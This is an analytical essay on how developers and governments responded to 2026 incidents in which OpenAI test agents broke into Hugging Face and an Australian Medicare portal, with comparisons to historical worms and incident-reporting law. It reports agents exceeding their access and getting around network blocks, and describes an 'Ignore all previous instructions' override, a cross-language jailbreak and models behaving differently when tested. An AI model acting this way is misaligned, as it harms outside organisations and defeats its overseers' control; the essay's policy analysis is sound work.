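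OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No American law required it to, though the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators, as Fortune (2026) explains. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

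### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia did not notice when an OpenAI agent got around the blocks on its public website for Medicare statistics and read both public and non-public files. An OpenAI research team had asked the agent, an internal model, to study public spending on medicine. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

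Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The day count below starts on 18 June, the American date of the intrusion, which happened early on 19 June Australian time.

| Date | Step | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion after reviewing old agent runs | 55 |
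| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the intrusion doesn't come up | 75 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia address for security tips | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |

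The meeting on 1 September comes from a Guardian Australia report that Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* relays.

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took about eight weeks to discover what its agent had done and another four to tell anyone in Australia. The Australian government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox that received OpenAI's email only once a day, and the inbox attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email still took more than a day to reach anyone, and senior officials didn't hear about it for another week.

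The first eight weeks are easier to excuse than the next four, because the agent's visit was a tiny part of OpenAI's records and the review that found it covered billions of runs. For the next four weeks, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government website that anyone else could have used and only Services Australia could fix. OpenAI evidently knew how to report such a flaw quickly, since in July it had reported one in Artifactory to JFrog within about a day of finding that its agents had used it.

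Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff had also treated the intrusion as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact. Neither explanation, though plausible, justifies waiting four weeks to send a short warning. Kwon called the response "not good enough" and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email.

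OpenAI was slow to tell the public as well. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting cases in which models do things nobody intended, along with six reports, none of them about the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track". Coordinated disclosure allows a delay before publication, but it requires the finder to tell the system's owner promptly.

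The public learned of the intrusion in late September from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. His government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would support.

### Anthropic and Google

Delays also occurred at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, so the oldest case was three to four months old. Google confirmed an incident from a May test only around 19 September, about four months later and after a press report.

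These intervals include the time taken both to notice an incident and to disclose it, so they don't show that either company knew and stayed silent for months. But as with the Medicare portal, the developer was in the best position to notice the incidents, because it can search the records of what its models did, while a victim may see only a few odd requests among thousands.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for intrusions into Australian government websites. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that the company had found none. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have checked this result, and the Medicare case shows that a developer can easily overlook a single visit.

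### What the companies changed

OpenAI acted much faster inside the company than it did in telling Australia:

| Date in July | Action | Days since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Began stopping ExploitGym runs | 0 |
| 20 | Blocked the test completely and cut the research systems' outside connections | 1 |
| 23 | Reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack | 4 |
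| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it | 6 |
| 29 | Found and shut down one more version | 10 |

The last entry suggests that even a developer can take more than a week to find every running version of its own model. Still, OpenAI paused training of the model within six days. It later took more than four times as long to tell Services Australia about an intrusion it had already recorded.

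It also told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already published its notice and was looking for the attacker, while nobody in Australia was asking questions. The attack on Hugging Face was also far more serious. If outside pressure explains even part of the difference, developers will be slowest to report the intrusions that only they know about.

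OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff confirmed that the activity was real but let it continue. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this attack.

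Kwon also promised that OpenAI would tell victims immediately, even with incomplete information. In an early sign of improvement, shortly before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to real-time monitoring. Australia's complaints were already front-page news by then, so this case doesn't show how the company will behave without that public attention.

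OpenAI is still reviewing agent tests back to November 2025 for older incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and the week before the inquiry's hearing it said it was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, according to Information Age.

These delays would matter far more in an outbreak. An AI-driven worm that doubled every two days could reach two million devices in about six weeks if it never ran out of targets. Even a 48-hour delay would let it double once, and OpenAI took up to eight weeks just to notice the Medicare intrusion. A worm of that size would be easier to notice than one visit to a statistics website, because many victims would see it at once. But early on, when the worm would be easiest to stop, its infections could look much like that visit.

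## Whether advanced AI poses the same coordination problem

The delay over the Medicare portal resembles the older delays with worms. OpenAI knew about the flaw, but only Services Australia could fix it, just as the people who understood the Morris worm seldom ran the machines it attacked. Such resemblances suggest a broader argument about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the more capable ones that developers expect to build next:

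1. When an advanced AI system causes harm, much of it falls on people outside the company that built it.
2. The harm can grow faster than companies and governments make decisions.
3. Many parties have to act to prevent or stop it, and the least careful can undo the work of the rest.
4. In digital security, these conditions led to late responses.
5. Advanced AI will therefore also meet late responses, unless people make arrangements beforehand.

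This argument from comparison requires only that the same causes delay responses to worms and to advanced AI. Its conclusion is weaker if far fewer parties have to act with AI, but matters more if a late response would do more damage.

### When a comparison supports a policy

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that each comparison fits only some possible kinds of AI. Nuclear-style inspection could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. Light rules like the internet's could suit AI that poses little risk. Genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on limits among themselves, could be a model for AI that is dangerous but cheap to build.

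The first three columns below summarise his cases, and the last applies them to the AI of 2026:

| Technology | What happened | What the result depended on | Does advanced AI share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Ten states acquired them, when President Kennedy had feared up to 25 by the 1970s | Material that inspectors can track | Partly; they can track chips, but not copies of a model |
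| The internet | Private bodies developed it through open standards | Few visible risks to safety at the start | No |
| Encryption | US export controls failed to keep it from determined users | Software that anyone could copy | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists everywhere observed a voluntary pause in the 1970s | A small group that agreed on the risks | Not yet |

A comparison with an earlier case supports a policy only if whatever made the policy work then is also present now. Nuclear inspection works because nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. Controlling AI chips could work in a similar way as long as dangerous models need data-centre hardware, as they did in the Palisade replication tests. It would work less well if capable models could run on cheap TV boxes.

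Getting this wrong can do harm. Export controls on encryption led companies to build deliberately weak versions into their products, and in 2023 researchers found a related flaw in a radio standard that emergency services use. Vermeer ends by quoting the scholar Matthijs Maas, who wrote that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". That seems too pessimistic, because we can rule out some of the wrong lessons by asking what each result depended on.

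The internet's designers saw few dangers, so they didn't build in checks on return addresses or routes, and operators are still adding them decades later. Vermeer connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms become obvious only after it has become hard to change. People have worried about AI's dangers from the start, which is an advantage, but early rules may still target the wrong dangers.

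### Harm to outsiders and its speed

In the incidents of 2026, Hugging Face and Services Australia had to deal with intrusions by another company's agents. But the incidents also hurt OpenAI, which paused training and carried out an expensive review of old tests. If such consequences are serious enough, developers have a selfish reason to be careful.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that the safest self-driving car companies did best, and they think safety was part of the reason. Waymo was cautious and succeeded, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. However, a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example supports enforcement at least as much as it supports leaving safety to the market.

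Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm. AI agents can resemble either. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but Services Australia might never have discovered the agent that visited its portal. Developers probably have the least incentive to prevent harm that only they can trace.

The essay also questions whether AI can cause harm quickly. Organisations normally try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything important, and a reckless system would fail at that stage. This is a good reason to doubt that hospitals or banks will suddenly hand over control to AI. But during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took over several groups of machines within hours. OpenAI had not yet released the model behind most of the attack.

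Criminals don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI either, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The claim about speed is therefore convincing for break-ins and for conventional worms built with AI's help. It is weaker for worms that carry their own model, since tests so far suggest these would take weeks to spread widely.

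### How many parties have to act

The best reason to expect AI to be easier to coordinate is that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas millions of operators had to install the patch against WannaCry. Suppose each developer independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping adequate safeguards. The chance that all of them do is 77 per cent with five developers but only 8 per cent with fifty. The Conficker Working Group likewise won the cooperation of domain registries but failed to win that of the far more numerous computer owners.

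The group that has to cooperate doesn't stay small, though. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download or pay to use are at most a few months behind the best ones. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, each user decides which safeguards to keep. An agreement among the leading developers therefore mainly delays the point at which many more people have to cooperate. The lag could be longer for some dangerous abilities than for general performance, so a few months is only a rough guide.

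Rivalry between states makes agreement harder even in a very small group. Two governments may both be willing to hold back, but only if each trusts the other to do the same, just as each of the two firms would protect its systems only if its partner did. No higher authority can punish a government that breaks its promise, and AI models are easier to hide than missiles. Vermeer thinks international competition may be the greatest source of risk from AI development.

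Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about a race between countries to deploy AI carelessly, because the accidents would mostly harm the country that allowed them. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. This reasoning is plausible for a faulty medical program, but it doesn't hold for agents that can break into computers abroad, as an American company's agent did in Australia. Their argument also leaves out military AI, where rivalry probably matters most.

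Rivalry can also leave defenders without the tools they need. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares some countries with underfunded organisations that run old systems. These countries' enemies can attack with the best models, but their own defenders may lack them because of price, poor infrastructure or another country's export rules. Access can also end suddenly, as it did when the US government made Anthropic take Mythos offline in June.

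The number of parties that must act also depends on the task. A few developers can prevent some attacks at the source, but schools, hospitals and power companies still have to patch their own machines. Participants in a roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) noted that private companies have most of the expertise in advanced AI, while poorly funded public bodies are responsible for responding to a crisis. Having few developers is therefore an advantage, but mostly in the first months after a new ability appears.

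### Malware with an author and AI with a goal

Defenders have already faced opponents who adapt. When they blocked the domain names Conficker used, its author responded by generating far more. A sceptic could say that an AI system pursuing a goal adds nothing new, because there was always an intelligent attacker and the intelligence has only moved from a person to the software.

However, a worm that adapts itself differs greatly, though only in degree, from one that its author must update. Conficker's author needed weeks to release a new version, and all copies of a version worked the same way, so analysts who took one apart understood the rest. The Toronto prototype could plan a different attack on each machine. Police can also arrest an author, but arresting the person who launched an AI-driven worm wouldn't stop the copies from adapting.

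Advanced AI may differ in kind from malware in how reliably it can be tested. Analysts often run suspicious programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer where they can do no harm. Some malware looks for signs of a simulation, such as an unusually small hard drive, and behaves innocently if it finds them. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI model could also behave well in tests and differently after release. An analyst can usually find the lines of code that malware uses to check for a simulation, but nobody can yet reliably read a large model's intentions from its parameters.

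Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception by a model an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, can examine a model from the inside and can use other AI systems to detect it. These are advantages, but they help only if people act on what they find, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so before the attack on Hugging Face.

AI developers can also be slow for reasons unrelated to coordination. According to Williams-King and colleagues, from September 2022 to July 2024 users could get around the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". OpenAI controlled the models and didn't need millions of operators to install anything, but it still took 22 months to release a defence, and other tricks continued to work afterwards.

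The difficulty was that nobody knew a complete fix. A patch for WannaCry existed but people hadn't installed it, whereas there may be no patch for a badly behaved AI model. Prior agreements can settle who switches the model off, but only research can produce a repair. The argument from comparison is incomplete because not every late response is a failure to coordinate.

### The offence-defence balance

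A late response does less harm if new AI abilities help defenders more than attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes as both sides invest more. In their example, half a wall along a border is of little use because an invader can go round it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

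They found a similar pattern for software. Suppose a program has N unknown flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the number of flaws that the attacker can still use is on average:

A × (N − D) / N

If AI improves both sides' tools equally, a program with 100 flaws gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
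|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools leave attackers with more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of them, defenders miss so few that the attackers' advantage shrinks. Defenders do even better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools could make more likely.

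The model leaves out the patch gap. Suppose each side finds 75 flaws, but an operator has installed only 50 of the defender's 75 patches on a machine. Attackers can work out the other 25 flaws by studying the patches, and they have found about 19 that the defender missed. They can therefore use about 44 flaws on that machine, more than at any point in the table. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear. In practice, programmers and now AI tools keep adding them, so defenders gain an advantage only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

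Halstead and Righetti reach a similar conclusion about worms. AI can speed up the development of exploits and patches, but it does less to speed up the installation of patches. They expect a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws to increase the risk for two weeks to three months. Later, software makers can use the same abilities to remove flaws before release. Since Apple and Google replace their operating systems about once a year, defenders could plausibly start to benefit after 6 to 12 months. But if a more capable model arrives every few months, the next period of higher risk begins before defenders have benefited much from the previous model.

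Early evidence from Project Glasswing is encouraging. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American technology firms that had access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure did not change.

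That is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't simply give attackers more targets. It is weaker evidence that attacks became harder, since the number of exploited flaws didn't fall. Chinese and Russian firms may also disclose flaws differently from American ones. The software companies in the study had early access and large security teams, but a hospital that takes two months to install their patches may still be worse off.

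The result does not extend to every danger from AI. Defenders can eventually catch up in software because a program has a limited number of flaws and each patch removes some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues more broadly that new technologies rarely shift the balance between offense and defense. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects to his use of conflict death rates as evidence. This objection seems right, because death rates also depend on how often people choose to fight.

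### Whether there is a second attempt

People have recovered from every digital outbreak so far. Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the damage a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya could do today, based on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's that range from $85 billion to $193 billion. A $150 billion loss would be huge, but only about 0.2 per cent of world output in 2017.

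Halstead and Righetti also call major outbreaks warning shots, because they led defenders to improve security. But recovery sometimes depended on luck. NotPetya nearly wiped out all the data of the shipping company Maersk, but one crucial server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

The irreversibility objection is that a failure of advanced AI might leave nobody able to try again. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that more power would help, so it tries to gain control of the world's resources. A weak system that behaved like this would be a useful warning, but a superintelligent one, far more capable than any human, might succeed before people could stop it. Williams-King and colleagues warn that a safety failure in such a system could harm all of humanity.

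Past outbreaks are weak evidence about this danger. Even if there had been 20 major outbreaks and people had recovered from all of them, the chance that the next would be unrecoverable could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That limit also holds only if future outbreaks resemble past ones, and no past outbreak involved a superintelligent system.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and causes a disaster, a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later observations settled whether it would. A speculative risk can still deserve action while the answer is unknown, as the asteroid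 deserved further observation.

The Hugging Face attack showed that agents will sometimes break into outsiders' computers in ways their developer never intended. OpenAI shut these agents down, and the attack did not show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system.

If the irreversibility objection is right, the case for preparing in advance is stronger, but many digital security methods are less useful because they repair systems after a failure. Williams-King and colleagues look instead to NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program. At NASA's reported error rate, the program would contain about four bugs, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 in ordinary software of that size. However, engineers can specify fairly precisely what a spacecraft's software should do, and nobody has an equally precise description of safe behaviour for a general-purpose AI model.

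### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can cause harm, but they see it as a powerful technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control and that will change society gradually. They therefore favour resilience (the ability to limit harm and recover from it) over nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI).

Cybersecurity is one of their main examples. Society responded to worms by making software more secure rather than by restricting access to computers. Companies paid for reports of flaws, tested software automatically and improved operating systems and patching. Automated tools for finding flaws have long outperformed people at some tasks and are free to download, yet they have mostly been used for defence. The comparison with current AI is imperfect because most of those older tools found flaws and left the attack to a person,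 while AI agents can do both.

The essay also argues that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email can be marketing or fraud, depending on what the sender does with it. Mail filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. This is a strong argument against relying on a model's refusals alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that nonproliferation would make the world depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect everyone, as when worms spread through Windows in the 2000s. The risk is real, but a shared system is also easier to repair, because one company can protect millions of people with a single update, as Microsoft did with its firewall.

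Kapoor and Narayanan's history of worms leaves out how late many of the defences arrived, including the Windows firewall. In their follow-up, they acknowledge that early worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time. They also expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. Resilience therefore needs many parties to act in advance, and this account suggests that those parties often won't. This supports the argument from comparison more than it undermines it. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that their policies may be right but rejects their view of AI as just another tool.

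The disagreement matters most for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think early warning systems, incident reports and better defences would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. For now they recommend promoting them cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

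## Whether the same instruments would work for advanced AI

Incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour, has moved further into AI law than any other instrument borrowed from digital security. The others include patches, head starts for defenders, audits, liability and emergency powers. Each has an AI version, but some depend on things that are true of software but not of AI models.

### Reporting incidents

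California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act has its own schedule:

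| Law | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU, AI Act (Article 73) | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

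If an AI-driven worm doubled every two days, it would grow about 180-fold in 15 days but less than threefold in 72 hours. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is therefore much more useful against a spreading threat than California's 15-day deadline. It is also harder to evade because California's period starts when an incident is discovered, while New York's can also start when a developer learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has happened, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains.

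A short deadline is of little use if the law doesn't cover the incident. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York uses the same definition:

- Somebody gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage.
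- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. The intrusion into the Medicare portal would probably fall outside the definition. The Hugging Face attack might meet the fourth test, since OpenAI's agents got around its network restrictions, but a lawyer could argue that the agents hadn't deceived anyone. An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

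Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, by contrast, aims to get a flaw fixed before it does harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Requiring a report of every near miss could overwhelm the authorities, much as AI-generated reports overwhelmed software makers in early 2026. *Designing escalation criteria* suggests raising the alarm before harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. This seems a sensible compromise, because an AI-driven worm that had just begun to spread would meet all three conditions, while most odd behaviour by a chatbot would not.

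Reports made under the American laws also may not reach everyone who needs them. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the victim. If the laws had covered the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August, New York would have received a report by 15 August and California by 27 August, but Services Australia could still have been uninformed on 10 September. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act handles this better for ordinary products, because national response teams forward reports to the other countries where the product is on sale.

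OpenAI's excuse that it first wanted to understand the facts would be weaker under the American laws, because developers can correct a report later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this for New York. But a deadline helps only once somebody has noticed the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Both states will accept reports from the public, which could help when a victim notices an incident before the developer does.

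Many other countries have no firm duty to report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting them and a consequence for missing it. Two of the three came from the EU.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Starting in 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it reviews. These should give the first indication of whether developers report anything under such a narrow definition.

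Flaws in AI models are harder to disclose than flaws in software because often no single developer is responsible for them. Williams-King and colleagues cite attacks that worked on many companies' models. A researcher who tells one developer about such an attack leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely, as happened with PHP. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could help, but it would need something like the CVE numbers used for software to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether a recurring AI failure counts as one incident or many.

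### Patching a model

Berkeley could patch fingerd by replacing one routine. AI developers usually can't find an equivalent routine to replace, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together. Instead, they use safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests it should refuse. The model then has to generalise from those examples to requests it hasn't seen.

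Williams-King and colleagues give examples of this failing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused to explain which tools someone would need to break into a car when asked in either English or Japanese. When asked in Japanese to answer in English, it listed a hammer and a crowbar. The training examples may have covered each language separately but not the combination. Developers can add the missing combination, but that doesn't stop other tricks, and new ones are easy to find. Researchers have written about 9,000 papers on a similar problem in image-recognition models without finding a satisfactory lasting defence.

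The GPT-4o trick may no longer work, but the AgentWorm tests of 2026 exploited the same weakness, a model's inability to separate its owner's instructions from a stranger's text. Programs written in C and C++ have long had a comparable weakness. If a programmer makes a mistake with memory, they can run data as instructions, as happened in fingerd. After decades of patches, such mistakes still account for about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. Languages such as Rust largely prevent them.

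Williams-King and colleagues want AI developers to look for a similar design change, such as having simple, trustworthy code check a proof that an action is safe before the model carries it out. But nobody can yet define harm precisely enough for such a proof. Narrower rules look more achievable. A program outside the model can block contact with unapproved addresses without a definition of harm. OpenClaw's sandbox, which also works from outside the model, stopped AgentWorm completely.

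Developers can also filter a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes an account after five attempts, the chance falls to 5 per cent per account. But an attacker with 100 stolen accounts can still make 500 attempts, so the overall chance is again 99.3 per cent. Filters therefore work best together with checks on who is opening accounts, so they resemble a platform rule more than a patch.

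The developer of a closed model can update it for all customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can run them without any connection to the developer. The developer can publish a safer version, and websites can remove the old one, but neither step changes the copies people already have. Careful users may switch to the safer version, but attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

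Leaving a Windows machine unpatched mostly endangers its owner and neighbours, but a person who refuses the safer version of an open-weight model may be planning to do harm. Defenders then have to make later fixes in the software and networks the model could attack.

### A head start for defenders

If nobody can recall a released model, the period before release matters more. Halstead and Righetti asked their cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to compare three ways of releasing a model that could help moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits:

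| Policy | Who gets what |
|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download the model, without safeguards |
| Safeguarded release | Customers use it through the developer's service, which refuses requests to find or exploit flaws |
| Four-month head start | Seven vetted organisations get the unrestricted model, and the public gets the safeguarded one; after four months, anyone can download it without safeguards |

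The seven were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters.

Under open release, the median expert estimated a 41 per cent chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster estimated 15 per cent. In both groups, the median response favoured either alternative over open release. But individual respondents disagreed strongly about how much difference an alternative would make, and some thought the effect would be small. The survey had so few respondents that it is more useful for its arguments than for ranking the policies.

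Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly low-skilled attackers. A developer that hosts its own model can look for suspicious patterns of use, but it still has to tell criminals from honest researchers. Many respondents also worried that skilled attackers would steal the model's parameters, strip out the safeguards and sell exploits as a service.

The main complaint about the head start was that four months might be too short. Suppose a defender finds a flaw after two months and the software's maker needs another month to write the patch. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of patches for widely used software are in place two weeks to three months after release. Most users would then be protected somewhere between two weeks before the model becomes public and two months after.

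Operators can patch faster under pressure. In 2021, when attackers were already breaking into Exchange servers, operators patched 80 per cent of the servers within ten days and more than 92 per cent within 23 days. With a head start, operators face no such visible emergency, so they may patch more slowly. Several respondents also argued that eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit, because attackers could go on using the model for years. This argument seems too pessimistic about flaws that defenders fix in time, but it is right about code written later.

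In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to many users. The buffer exists without anyone having to agree to it, because the first models with a new ability are expensive and few companies can build them. Society can use this time to prepare, whereas trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fall.

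This view of what delay can achieve is realistic, but the buffer may be short and start with little notice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts. Mythos, which Anthropic unveiled about two months later, produced 181. If open models follow within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, a hospital has about one budget cycle to prepare. Mythos also wrote demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. Anthropic reported these results itself. Its teams were expert and well funded, so ordinary attackers would probably do worse at first.

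In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the preparations societies could make into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For a worm, that could mean prosecuting people who launch one, patching machines and keeping backups offline. They argue that limiting what developers release gets harder as more of them can build a given model, so societies need measures that work after it has spread. The worms of 2017 suggest that such preparation is necessary but difficult to carry out, because it falls to the same operators who left a free patch uninstalled for two months.

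### Auditors, liability and insurance

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes duties similar to California's and adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An earlier version of New York's law also required a yearly audit. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 involves outside auditors too, but it is voluntary.

Auditing is practical for AI because there are few large developers, but it is less clear what auditors should check. SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. An auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises, but a company that promised little will pass easily. As with the routing scheme MANRS, outsiders would learn more from tests than from promises.

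New York is building some capacity for such tests. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. Its reviewers will need access to records as well as finished models, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the main model was released. Large developers in both states must regularly send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that developers have a lot of discretion over what it contains. Auditors should also be able to choose what they examine, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not do.

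Fines give developers a modest incentive to comply. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI says its review of old agent tests costs more than $500,000 a day, so the largest fine would pay for less than a week of that work. A large developer probably worries more about bad publicity than about fines.

Liability could be much more expensive. The EU's new Product Liability Directive can apply to AI products, but a company such as Hugging Face can't claim under it. A law aimed at this kind of harm would also have to cover models that are still in testing.

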